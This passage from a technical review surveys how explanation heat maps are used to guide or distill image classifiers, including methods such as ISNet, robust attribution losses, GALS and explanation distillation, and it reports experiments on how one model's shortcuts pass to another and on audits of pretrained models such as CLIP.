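| Right-for-the-right-reasons | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Segment the dog, then classify | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ISNet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The Grad-CAM penalty made almost no difference to behaviour on the dogs. It helped more on faces, raising the score with wrong shapes from 0.40 to 0.63, but ISNet scored 0.81 on faces in all three conditions. On the dogs, an ordinary network trained without any shapes scored 0.56, so training on the biased photographs barely lowered ISNet's score.

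ISNet also did well without a planted shortcut. On COVID-19 X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.55 for both the ordinary network and the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. This is the best evidence that penalizing a heat map can change what a network uses, and it conflicts with a simple reading of Dembinsky and colleagues' results. Their penalties used plain gradients for the correct class only. If those were gradients of logits, as in their evaluation, a shortcut could still affect predictions by lowering the scores of the other classes. They did not test relevance propagation, so their small gains in accuracy may reflect the maps they chose more than the limits of explanation-guided training in general. However, Bassi and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves, and a fixed shape in the background is the kind of shortcut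 for which a mask works best.

### Robust attribution losses

Even an input gradient for the right output can miss a shortcut. Suppose the "horse" score rises as a tag's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays the same from 0.5 to 1. In a photograph with a fully bright tag, the gradient at the tag is zero, so the penalty is also zero, even though removing the tag would lower the score.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each picture. With $\ell$ for the classification loss, $m$ for a mask that is 1 on irrelevant pixels, and $\xi$ for a change of size less than $\epsilon$, their loss is

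$$L = \ell + \lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so $\xi$ alters only the masked region. If the gradient there stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, no change within it can move the score by more than $\delta\epsilon$. In the example, an $\epsilon$ above 0.5 would reach the brightness at which the tag starts to matter. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the penalty would still miss that threshold.

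Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. One takes the worst of several random changes. Another searches step by step for a bad change, as an attacker would. Both can miss the worst case. The third, a certified method, calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient, so it never underestimates the maximum but often overestimates it.

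The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the group of pictures where it does worst. This is often the group where the shortcut misleads it. The digits and the first set of skin pictures have planted patches. In the second skin set, about half of the benign cases happen to include a coloured patch, and in the plant pictures the shortcut is the background.

| Training | Digits | Skin, planted | Skin, natural | Plants |
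|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Right-for-the-right-reasons | 85% | 68% | 63% | 65% |
| Best earlier method | 88% | 70% | 71% | 76% |
| Robust, random changes | 89% | 69% | 78% | 66% |
| Robust, searched changes | 90% | 70% | 67% | 79% |
| Robust, certified | 95% | 78% | 72% | 82% |

The "best earlier method" combines the right-for-the-right-reasons loss with a penalty on changes in the output. The certified version beat it on all four datasets, though by less than a point on the natural skin images, where results varied by about nine points between runs. Ghitu and colleagues report no certified results for their two largest networks. For one of these, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ImageNet, the searched version kept accuracy at 99.1% and made the network more sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings.

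These scores measure behaviour, so a network could not have achieved them by changing its maps alone, but they don't show whether the masks caused the improvement. Ghitu and colleagues first found that, in every method that used weight decay (the term that keeps the weights small), accuracy hardly changed when they supplied fewer masks. They suspect that weight decay produced much of the robustness in earlier work, or was at least necessary for it. In the placebo result, too, a general restraint on learning produced the improvement credited to the cues. When they reduced weight decay along with the masks, the older methods got worse quickly. The certified version used no weight decay and still performed well as long as it had some masks.

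They also damaged the masks on purpose. Moving a mask away from the shortcut lowered accuracy, particularly on the skin pictures with the planted shortcut, so the mask's location mattered in these experiments. Enlarging the mask did the most harm, because it then penalised the use of the object, while shrinking it had little effect. Partial outlines like those from class activation maps would make the mask too large, since everything outside an animal's head would count as irrelevant.

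Every method that needs a mask has another limitation. If a dataset contains several shortcuts and the mask covers only some, the network may rely more on the rest. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a problem with finding shortcuts rather than with the loss.

### The value of a corrected map as a label

None of these experiments trained another model on the corrected maps, so the maps' value as labels has to be inferred. That value depends on what the other model is supposed to learn.

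If the task is to locate objects, a corrected map that highlights the shirt is a good label even if the network still uses the coloured square. But Dembinsky and colleagues found that overlap with the item's outline, averaged over many cut-offs, improved less than the share of attribution on the item, so the improvement is smaller than the 14 points suggest. For training pictures that already have masks, the masks are better labels than maps that imitate them. Corrected maps can therefore help only on new pictures, where a small hand-outlined sample would show how accurate they are.

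If a second model is supposed to copy the source model's decisions, a corrected map can be worse than an uncorrected one. Suppose this student model learns from both the source's answers and its maps. The answers may still depend on the square, and the student can learn that dependence while its maps, like the source's, highlight the shirt. The correction would then have hidden the error before the student started training, whereas an uncorrected map would have shown a reviewer that something was wrong.

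Tests of the source model's behaviour can justify more trust. ISNet's scores hardly changed when the shapes were removed or pointed to the wrong breed, so a student that copied it would have inherited little of that shortcut. When the shortcut is unknown, a weaker check is to compute the map with a different kind of method from the one used in training. If gradients highlight the shirt but hiding the corner changes the answer, the map is not ready to be used as a label.

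A team with object masks may not need corrected maps. It can train the further model on full pictures and on copies that show only the object, as in the Sufficiency objective. This keeps the source model's errors out of the labels, although masking would not remove a colour cast.

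## Experiments in which one model's explanations teach another

Several teams have trained one network, the student, on another network's heat maps and then measured what the student learned. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose a source model they had reason to trust. The results show that a map's content can change which parts of an input the student uses, but they are much weaker evidence about what a student learns from a source model with a known flaw.

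### CLIP's heat maps as guidance

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, wanted a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. CLIP is poor at this distinction, but it can usually find a bird in a picture, so they used its heat maps and ignored its answers. Their method, GALS, works as follows:

1. Someone writes two prompts that describe the task in general terms, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
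2. CLIP scores how well each prompt matches a training picture, and Grad-CAM explains each score with a 7×7 map. GALS averages the two maps, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.
3. A second network, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, learns from the pictures and their labels, with a penalty for sensitivity to places where CLIP's map is low.

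With $A_i$ for CLIP's map of picture $X_i$, $y_i$ for the true label and $\hat y_i$ for the network's prediction, the loss over $m$ pictures is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_i y_i\cdot\log \hat y_i + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_i\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|$$

The second term adapts the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, with CLIP's map in place of a mask drawn by a person.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In one version, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land, and in a harder version none do. The test pictures show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. The table lists accuracy averaged over the four combinations of bird and background, and accuracy on the worst combination.

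| Training | 5% exceptions: average | 5% exceptions: worst group | No exceptions: average | No exceptions: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 73.2% | 43.5% | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 80.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary network | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Network with a built-in attention map (ABN) | 86.0% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| Network with CLIP's maps (GALS) | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

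In the harder version, CLIP's maps raised accuracy in the worst group by 22 points. The student also did better than CLIP itself, so a source's poor answers need not limit a student that learns only from its maps. But a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features from the biased pictures did slightly worse than the ordinary network.

Petryk and colleagues also checked whether the peak of the student's own heat map fell on the bird. They computed these maps with RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. In the harder version, the peak fell on the bird in 59% of pictures, compared with 46% after ordinary training. Their training had used input gradients, so the improvement extended to a kind of map that training had not targeted. In the experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues, much of the improvement was limited to the kind of map used in training. ABN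 was more accurate than the ordinary network, but its peak fell on the bird in only 26% of pictures.

### Changing the prompt from bird to landscape

In the version without exceptions, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so the training labels fit two tasks equally well, naming the bird and naming the background. Petryk and colleagues kept the training pictures and labels but changed the prompts to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". When tested on backgrounds, the network scored 89.0% on average and 80.2% in the worst group, compared with 86.8% and 72.9% for an ordinary network.

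The two prompts produced students whose accuracy on birds differed by at least 19 percentage points. In half of the test groups, the bird is on its usual background, and a network can be right about both tasks. In the other half, the two tasks have opposite answers, so a two-class network is right about exactly one of them on each picture. Its average scores on the two tasks therefore cannot add up to more than 150%. Given this limit, the student trained with landscape maps would have scored at most 61% on birds, while the one trained with bird maps scored 80%.

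Both cases used the same source model, pictures, labels and student design, so the switch is the clearest sign that a map's content can influence a student's behaviour. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, random regions had worked as well as relevant ones, but here students given different maps from one source behaved differently.

The two experiments differed in more than their prompts. With the landscape prompts, the penalty was ten times weaker, and GALS combined the maps by taking the maximum at each pixel instead of the average. The validation labels also described backgrounds in the second experiment, which probably affected which networks the team kept. The ordinary networks scored 69.8% on birds and 86.8% on backgrounds, but the one tested on backgrounds could have scored at most 63% on birds, so the two scores must have come from different networks. The landscape maps therefore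 strengthened a reliance on backgrounds that the student would largely have acquired anyway, whereas the bird maps worked against it.

For someone who wants a bird classifier, a map that highlights the landscape is wrong. The experiment suggests that a student trained on such a map would still rely on the background, perhaps a little more than before.

### When CLIP's map misses the object

Petryk and colleagues show several pictures in which CLIP's map missed the bird, meat or person that the prompt described. In these pictures, the student's map also did not focus on the object. In one picture of a person, it highlighted much the same features as an ordinary network's map.

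If CLIP's map highlights the reeds next to a duck instead of the duck, the loss penalises the student for using the duck but not for using the reeds. An occasional miss should matter little, since the student learns one set of weights from thousands of maps. Missing every duck of a certain colour would be more serious. Petryk and colleagues do not report how often CLIP missed or whether the misses followed a pattern, so their examples show that misses happen but not how much they harm the student. The team automatically replaced any map that had no heat at all with the map from the other prompt, but this check does not detect heat in the wrong place.

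### Apparent gender, and maps from different sources

The same team tested GALS on photographs that people had captioned with words such as "man", "woman" or "person", so the labels record how someone looked to the captioners. The training set had 10,565 men and 4,802 women, and an ordinary network too often labeled women as men. GALS used maps for the neutral prompts "an image of a person" and "a photo of a person".

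| Training | Men labelled correctly | Men labelled "woman" | Women labelled correctly | Women labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 6.2% | 66.8% | 28.6% |
| More weight on rarer classes | 80.2% | 11.2% | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| ABN | 84.8% | 4.6% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| GALS | 79.8% | 11.8% | 74.2% | 22.6% |

The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 16.8 points to 5.6. Two thirds of the reduction came from more correct answers for women and one third from fewer correct answers for men, whom the network labelled "woman" almost twice as often as before. Petryk and colleagues warn that CLIP may have learned gender and racial stereotypes from its training data. The neutral prompt probably limits how much these stereotypes affect the map, since it refers only to a person. A prompt such as "a photo of a woman" might make the map reflect them more.

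They also compared two versions of CLIP as the source, one built on a ResNet50 and one on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of square tiles. Each source guided three kinds of student, which differed in the map that the penalty acted on. These are validation scores:

| Student's map | Source of the guidance | Men correct | Women correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
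| Input gradients (GALS) | CLIP ResNet50 | 82.2% | 72.2% | 10.0 |
| Input gradients | CLIP ViT | 87.0% | 68.6% | 18.4 |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP ResNet50 | 83.4% | 66.2% | 17.2 |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP ViT | 85.8% | 70.2% | 15.6 |
| Built-in attention | CLIP ResNet50 | 90.6% | 60.4% | 30.2 |
| Built-in attention | CLIP ViT | 84.4% | 68.4% | 16.0 |

Changing the source moved the gap 8 points in one direction for the first kind of student and 14 points in the other direction for the last. A source's effect on fairness thus seems to depend on how the student uses its maps, so a team could not establish that a source is safe by testing it with only one kind of student. On the bird pictures, the ViT maps gave slightly higher accuracy with all three kinds of student. Readers cannot trace any difference to a flaw in a source, because nobody had established what either source got wrong. The table of scores also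 omits the spread across repeated runs.

### Matching a sound teacher's maps

Explanation distillation is stricter than GALS. If a source's map highlights a copyright tag, GALS only stops discouraging the student from using the tag, but explanation distillation trains the student to respond to it.

Bassi and colleagues measure the distance between the teacher's map $g^T$ and the student's map $g^S$ as

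$$d(g^T, g^S) = \frac{\|g^T - g^S\|_1}{\sqrt{\|g^T\|_1\,\|g^S\|_1}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of all the pixels. The denominator keeps the loss stable when the two maps start at different scales. They average the distance over several resolutions, because coarse maps are less noisy and easier to match. Half of the time the maps explain the class that the teacher ranks highest, and otherwise a random other class. This helps to catch cues that work by lowering a rival class's score.

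Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each pixel a score, and the scores for a class roughly add up to that class's logit. A student that matches the teacher's LRP maps for every class therefore nearly matches the teacher's outputs, so it can learn to classify without seeing any labels.

They tested the idea on three sets of pictures in which a cue gave away the class of every training picture:

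- In the first set, each digit had its own colour. The teacher had trained on randomly coloured digits.
- The second set had dogs of two breeds, each with its own kind of tie. The teacher was CLIP, which scored 96% whichever tie a dog wore.
- In the third set, each kind of object had its own kind of background. The teacher only ever saw these pictures with the background replaced by noise.

The table gives each student's accuracy with the usual cues and with the cues swapped between classes.

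| Student learns from | Digits: usual | Digits: swapped | Dogs: usual | Dogs: swapped | Objects: usual | Objects: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100% | 0.2% | 92.1% | 62.4% | 73.4% | 9.8% |
| Teacher's outputs | 100% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 75.2% | 84.7% | 52.4% |
| Teacher's input gradients | 98.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% | 72.3% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Teacher's Grad-CAM maps | – | – | 70.3% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 23.8% |
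| Teacher's LRP maps | 99.2% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 69.2% |
| (Teacher itself) | 98.6% | 98.7% | 96% | 96% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Training with LRP maps brought the student close to the teacher's robustness on digits and objects. But training on the teacher's outputs alone raised the score on swapped digits from 0.2% to 87.3%, so much of the benefit came from having a sound teacher. On the dogs, the student trained with LRP maps classified only two more of the 101 test photographs correctly than the one trained on outputs.

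On the objects, a student that matched Grad-CAM maps lost 43 points when the backgrounds were swapped, while one that matched LRP maps lost 4. The student that matched input gradients did badly even with the usual backgrounds, which suggests that it never learned the task. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradients of large networks.

The students in the object experiment also started from the teacher's weights. This alone cannot explain their robustness, because the teacher scored only about 15% on pictures with their backgrounds intact, but it could have made the maps easier to match.

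All three teachers ignored the cue, either because they were trained to or because they never saw it. Bassi and colleagues did not test a biased teacher, so their results do not measure how much of a teacher's bias would pass to the student.

### Two teachers with different habits

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, added map matching to ordinary distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. Their loss is

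$$L = L_{KD} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(E_T, E_S)\big)$$

where $L_{KD}$ is the ordinary distillation loss, $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the two models' maps for the class that the teacher predicts, and sim is the cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength.

"Good Teachers Explain" trained students on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The teacher had learned to focus on the bird, and the paper tested the models on birds shown against the opposite background.

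| Student | Outputs only: accuracy | Outputs only: agreement with teacher | With maps: accuracy | With maps: agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 55.5% | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 59.0% | 37.8% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 57.1% | 37.0% | 68.6% |

The maps helped every student, but all four still scored below the 50% expected from guessing because they mostly relied on the background. The teacher itself was right on only 61.2% of these pictures.

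These figures also show how seldom a student was right where its teacher was wrong. Let $t$ and $a$ be the shares of pictures that the teacher and the student get right, and $b$ the share that both get right. With two classes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = b + (1 - t - a + b)$$

For ConvNeXt with maps, $b$ is 28.9%, which leaves 3.3% of pictures on which the student was right and the teacher wrong. For the other students with maps, this share is also between 3% and 4%. This does not prove that the students copied the teacher's mistakes, since a student that always followed the background would probably fail on many of the same pictures.

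Another experiment by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues comes closer to testing inheritance. They used two teachers for PASCAL VOC. One had learned to keep the heat in its maps inside the boxes that people had drawn around objects, and the other to make the hot area overlap with the boxes as fully as possible. Each taught a student of the same design on the same photographs. All the models were B-cos networks, which are designed so that an explanation follows directly from the network's computation.

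| Model | "Inside" teacher: heat inside the box | "Inside" teacher: overlap | "Overlap" teacher: heat inside the box | "Overlap" teacher: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| Student without a teacher | 50.0 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Student, outputs only | 60.1 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 35.7 |
| Student, outputs and maps | 71.1 | 24.8 | 60.3 | 45.7 |

The teachers' overlap scores differed by 28.4 points. Their students' scores differed by 20.9 points when the students matched the teachers' maps and by 4.1 points when they matched only the outputs. About three quarters of the difference therefore carried over to students that matched maps, and about one seventh to students that matched only outputs.

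The student of the "inside" teacher also picked up a weakness. Its overlap score was 24.8, lower than that of a student with no teacher and well below that of the student that learned from outputs. But its accuracy in naming objects, measured by F1, was 67.6%, compared with 58.0% for the student with no teacher. A team that looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the change in the maps.

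In this experiment, a student measurably acquired a shortcoming from another model's explanations. The result is limited as evidence about shortcuts because training pushed the student to match the maps, so a change in its maps is expected. Also, neither teacher relied on a planted cue that the researchers could remove to see whether answers changed.

Explanation maps helped most when data was scarce. With 50 ImageNet photographs per class, adding Grad-CAM maps raised a ResNet student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%, but with the full dataset they made no difference. This fits the linear copying result, in which explanations supply information missing from a small set of examples. Maps computed once and stored also helped, raising a B-cos student's accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7% with 50 photographs per class. A source model can therefore influence a student long after the source was last run.

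### What passes through outputs alone

A student's explanation maps can come to resemble its teacher's even when the teacher's maps aren't used in training. Ojha and colleagues compared students that learned from a teacher with students of the same design that learned only from labels. They tested three kinds of distillation: matching the teacher's class probabilities, matching its features at an intermediate layer, and a contrastive method that pulls the two models' features for the same image together. For each of 5,000 test images, they checked which student's Grad-CAM map was more similar to the teacher's. The distilled student's map was closer more often than chance in both pairs of networks they tried, though less clearly for students that matched intermediate features.

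They then made tiny changes to pictures to fool the teacher, and tested the students on the ones that worked. Pictures that fooled a ResNet50 teacher also fooled a ResNet18 44% of the time if it had trained without the teacher, and 52% of the time if it had trained to match the teacher's probabilities. To check whether distillation had simply made students easier to fool, they also tested one set of students on pictures made to fool an unrelated network. Those pictures worked at almost the same rate on both kinds of student, 69% of the time on those trained without a teacher and about 71% on those trained with one.

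Their experiment on colour is a good model for research on explanations, because it compared two teachers. One ResNet50 had trained on pictures with altered colours and the other had not. No student saw altered colours in training. The researchers then measured how often a student gave the same answer to a photograph and a recoloured copy:

| Student learns from | Colour-trained teacher | Ordinary teacher |
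|---|---|---|
| Labels only (no teacher) | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Teacher's probabilities | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Teacher's intermediate features | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Contrastive matching of features | 79.4% | 71.3% |

For a student that matched probabilities, distillation from the ordinary teacher accounts for a rise of less than 3 points, and the teacher's training on colour accounts for another 8 points.

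An undesirable trait passed from teacher to student in a similar way. The team trained a teacher to classify gender from faces, using 4,000 faces from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. A student that trained alone on a different mix of faces was about equally accurate for all groups. Learning from the teacher raised its accuracy overall, but less for the seventh group, on which the teacher did poorly. This inequality arose even though the student's own training data included 2,000 correctly labeled faces from that group.

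These effects shrank when the teacher and student had different architectures. Pictures that fooled a ViT fooled a ResNet18 about 22% of the time without distillation and 22% to 23% of the time with it. Convolutional networks from different families were similar enough to pass on the weakness. Distillation from a VGG19 raised the rate for a ResNet18 from 36% to between 43% and 49%.

Training a student to match a teacher's heat maps may pass on the teacher's traits even when the two have different architectures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained a ViT to match the maps of a convolutional teacher. The ViT divides images into tiles 16 pixels wide, so its maps normally change when the picture shifts by a few pixels and recover after a shift of 16. After this training, they recovered every 4 pixels, as the teacher's did. A ViT trained to match only the teacher's outputs kept the period of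 16. A different architecture therefore gives a student that learns from maps less protection than the results on ordinary distillation would suggest.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that language models can pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits. A teacher model with a trait such as liking owls generated number sequences, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student model trained on the remaining sequences still acquired the trait. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

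They also proved that such transfer occurs in neural networks under certain conditions, and a short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved a small distance to $\theta_0 + \delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by an amount proportional to $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The part of that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

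$$\eta\,\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the difference between the models is no longer small, so the calculation does not apply.

This research concerns outputs, not attributions. The algebra would also hold for a student that matches heat maps, since a map depends on the weights too, but this is an inference that the experiments did not test. It is a reason for caution about students that start from their source's weights, as in Bassi and colleagues' object experiment, because they might pick up traits that nobody could find by looking at the maps.

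### Shortcuts that come from the student's own data

A student can also end up with a flaw that its teacher doesn't have. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled networks that recognise 1,000 kinds of object into smaller ones that only had to tell five kinds of wading bird apart. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training pictures, with a different digit for each kind of bird, but used random digits in the test pictures. The teachers had never learned to connect digits with birds, and the digits hardly affected them.

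| Teacher and student | Teacher | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, digit on every picture | Attention maps, digit on every picture | SubDistill, digit on every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 24.0% | 24.3% | 58.3% |

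Guessing would score 20%, so some students learned almost nothing about birds. They could match the teacher's answers on every training picture by reading the digit, so those answers could not show whether a student had learned to recognize the birds. Chormai and colleagues covered parts of the test pictures to measure how much each part affected the students' answers, and found that the weaker students depended mainly on the digit. In the worst case, the importance of each region to a student's answers was negatively correlated with its importance to the teacher's.

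Matching attention maps hardly helped. These maps add up the squared activity at each position in a layer, so they show where a network responds strongly, not what affects its answer. A teacher may respond strongly to a digit that has no effect on its answer, and the map would still direct the student to that digit. SubDistill, which some of the same researchers had developed, did much better, but two of its three students still scored below 70%. It finds the part of the teacher's internal activity that matters for the five birds and aligns the student with it layer by layer. All of these scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose each method's settings using pictures with random digits, which a team with only biased data would not have.

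These student models could read digits because of the pictures, but someone who discovered this in a student already in use might have blamed the teacher.

### Averaging sources, or turning a map against its own model

Some projects try to limit the influence of any one source. Ding, İmamoğlu and colleagues (2021), in *SalFBNet*, trained a network to predict where people look in a picture. Recording eye movements is expensive, so they had five existing models predict the gaze for 176,880 pictures and averaged the results to reduce the effect of each model's biases. One model's prediction, for instance, was shifted towards an animal's head in a picture where people had looked elsewhere. On pictures with real gaze data, the average had a correlation of 0.896 with human gaze, compared with 0.771 to 0.889 for the five models. The average was not best on every measure, but it was always close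 to the best model.

Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of five has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{5}\,(1 + 4\rho)$$

Averaging the five models' maps reduces the error variance to a fifth of its original value if their errors are unrelated, but only to three fifths if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Any bias that all five models share remains in full. Ding and colleagues then trained their network on real gaze data, which gave it a chance to correct such biases. Their maps predict human gaze rather than explain a classifier, so the study is evidence about model-made labels in general. Heat maps from several classifiers could be averaged in the same way, but this would do little to remove rails from the maps if every classifier had learned to associate rails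 with trains.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's explanations to retrain that same model. The method finds the regions of an image whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong class, covers them, and trains the model to give the right answer without them. A network that recognises swans only by the head then has to learn the neck and wings as well. The method raised the accuracy of a version of CLIP on ImageNet by 5.7%. A wrong explanation probably does less harm here than in distillation, because covering an irrelevant region has little effect on the model. But if the method covers too much of the swan, the best remaining evidence may be the water. Chen and colleagues include a check that the covered picture still shows the original object.

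### An experiment that would isolate inheritance

None of these studies compares students of a source model that has a known shortcut with students of an otherwise identical model that lacks it. The colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues uses this design for outputs, and the PASCAL VOC experiment with two teachers uses it for habits of explanation. The same design could be applied to the copyright tag.

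Two source networks start from the same weights and train on the same photographs, but with tags added differently. The first network's tags appear only on photographs of horses. The second network's training set has the same number of tags, placed on random photographs so that they don't help with classification. The researchers remove the tags from test photographs to confirm that only the first network depends on them, and check that both networks are equally accurate on photographs without tags. They use the same explanation method to produce maps from both networks for a new set of photographs.

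Students of a single design then train on the new photographs, with labels from people. Some match the flawed source's maps, some match the sound source's maps, and some get no maps. If $r$ is again the share of tagged horse photographs on which removing the tag flips a student's answer, then

- $r_{\text{flawed}} - r_{\text{sound}}$ measures what the student inherited from the flaw;
- $r_{\text{sound}} - r_{\text{none}}$ measures the effect of training on maps in general.

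The labels must not come from the sources, or the students could learn the flaw from the labels instead of the maps. Training another group of students on maps shuffled between photographs would show whether any effect depends on where the heat is.

The researchers would also need two versions of the students' photographs. In one, tags appear at random, so that a student can't learn the shortcut from its own data. In the other, tags still go with horses. With random tags, the two ways of using a map should give different results. A student that has to match the flawed source's maps has a reason to respond to the tag. A student under a GALS-style penalty doesn't, because the penalty only allows it to use the tag, and doing so wouldn't help it classify the photographs. With tags on horses, the flawed maps should harm both students. If the penalty proved safe with random tags, balancing the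 student's data would be a practical defence for that method.

Repeating the experiment with students that start from different weights, and with students that have a different architecture, would show whether inheritance requires the two models to be similar. Each condition needs several runs. In Petryk and colleagues' harder bird test, GALS's worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points. At that level of variation, ten runs per condition would reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

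Bassi and colleagues needed only about an hour on one consumer graphics card to train a student on LRP maps of digits. An experiment with coloured digits in place of tagged horses, with three kinds of student and ten runs of each, would take roughly 30 hours.

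## What audits of existing models and medical systems show

Many image systems build on a few pretrained models, so a shortcut in one of those models can affect tasks that the model's developers never considered. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024, preprint) examines four models trained without task-specific labels for such shortcuts. CLIP and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images, learned to match pictures with captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture. A team with a new task can run its pictures through one of these models and train a small classifier on the resulting features.

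### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Most heat maps explain the score for a class, but these models have no classes. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why a model treats two pictures as alike. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ for picture $x$, the similarity of two pictures is

$$y(x,x') = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

The BiLRP method uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each feature back to the pixels of both pictures, then multiplies the two results to show which pairs of regions make the pictures similar.

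PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the text printed on the images. CLIP matched two images of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower-left corner. On photographs of people holding fish, SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to the people, and CLIP responded to the people's faces.

The team then trained classifiers on the features and tested them on images where the cue no longer helped. They added a logo to every truck image, kept only fish photographs with people in them, and looked separately at X-rays from the more varied of two collections.

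| Source of the features | Task | Cue | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, cue no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 | printed text | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP | trucks | logos | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Supervised network | trucks | – | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | fish | faces | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | fish | people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | fish | people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | fish | – | 86.2% | 84.2% |

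The truck result is the best evidence that the flaw came from the source model. SimCLR, BarlowTwins and the supervised network lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on the same pictures. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on pictures with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the usual pictures hardly changed. This comes close to the matched-source design, since the task stayed the same and only the source's sensitivity to text changed.

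The COVID-19 result is harder to interpret. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of an X-ray's similarities to the training X-rays,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y(x,x_i) + \theta$$

so any similarity that comes from printed text feeds directly into the diagnosis. But the training data also encouraged the shortcut. Every positive case came from one collection, and 94% of the negative ones came from another with its own style of annotation. The classifier got all the test X-rays from the second collection right, but these were all negative, so recognising the collection would have been enough. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases from the first collection. That is 10 of 25 images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Without a comparison with another model's features, it is unclear how much of this error came from PubMedCLIP.

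BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw in a pretrained model can spread to every specialised model built on it. But the damage varies by task. CLIP lost 4.5 points on trucks and 2.7 points on fish, and the loss on fish was barely larger than the supervised network's.

Some of the flaws came from the model's design. One system that Kauffmann and colleagues audited detects faulty products by comparing each product's photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of sound ones. The system relied partly on fine-grained noise. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths this noise away, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Adding a blur at the input restored its performance.

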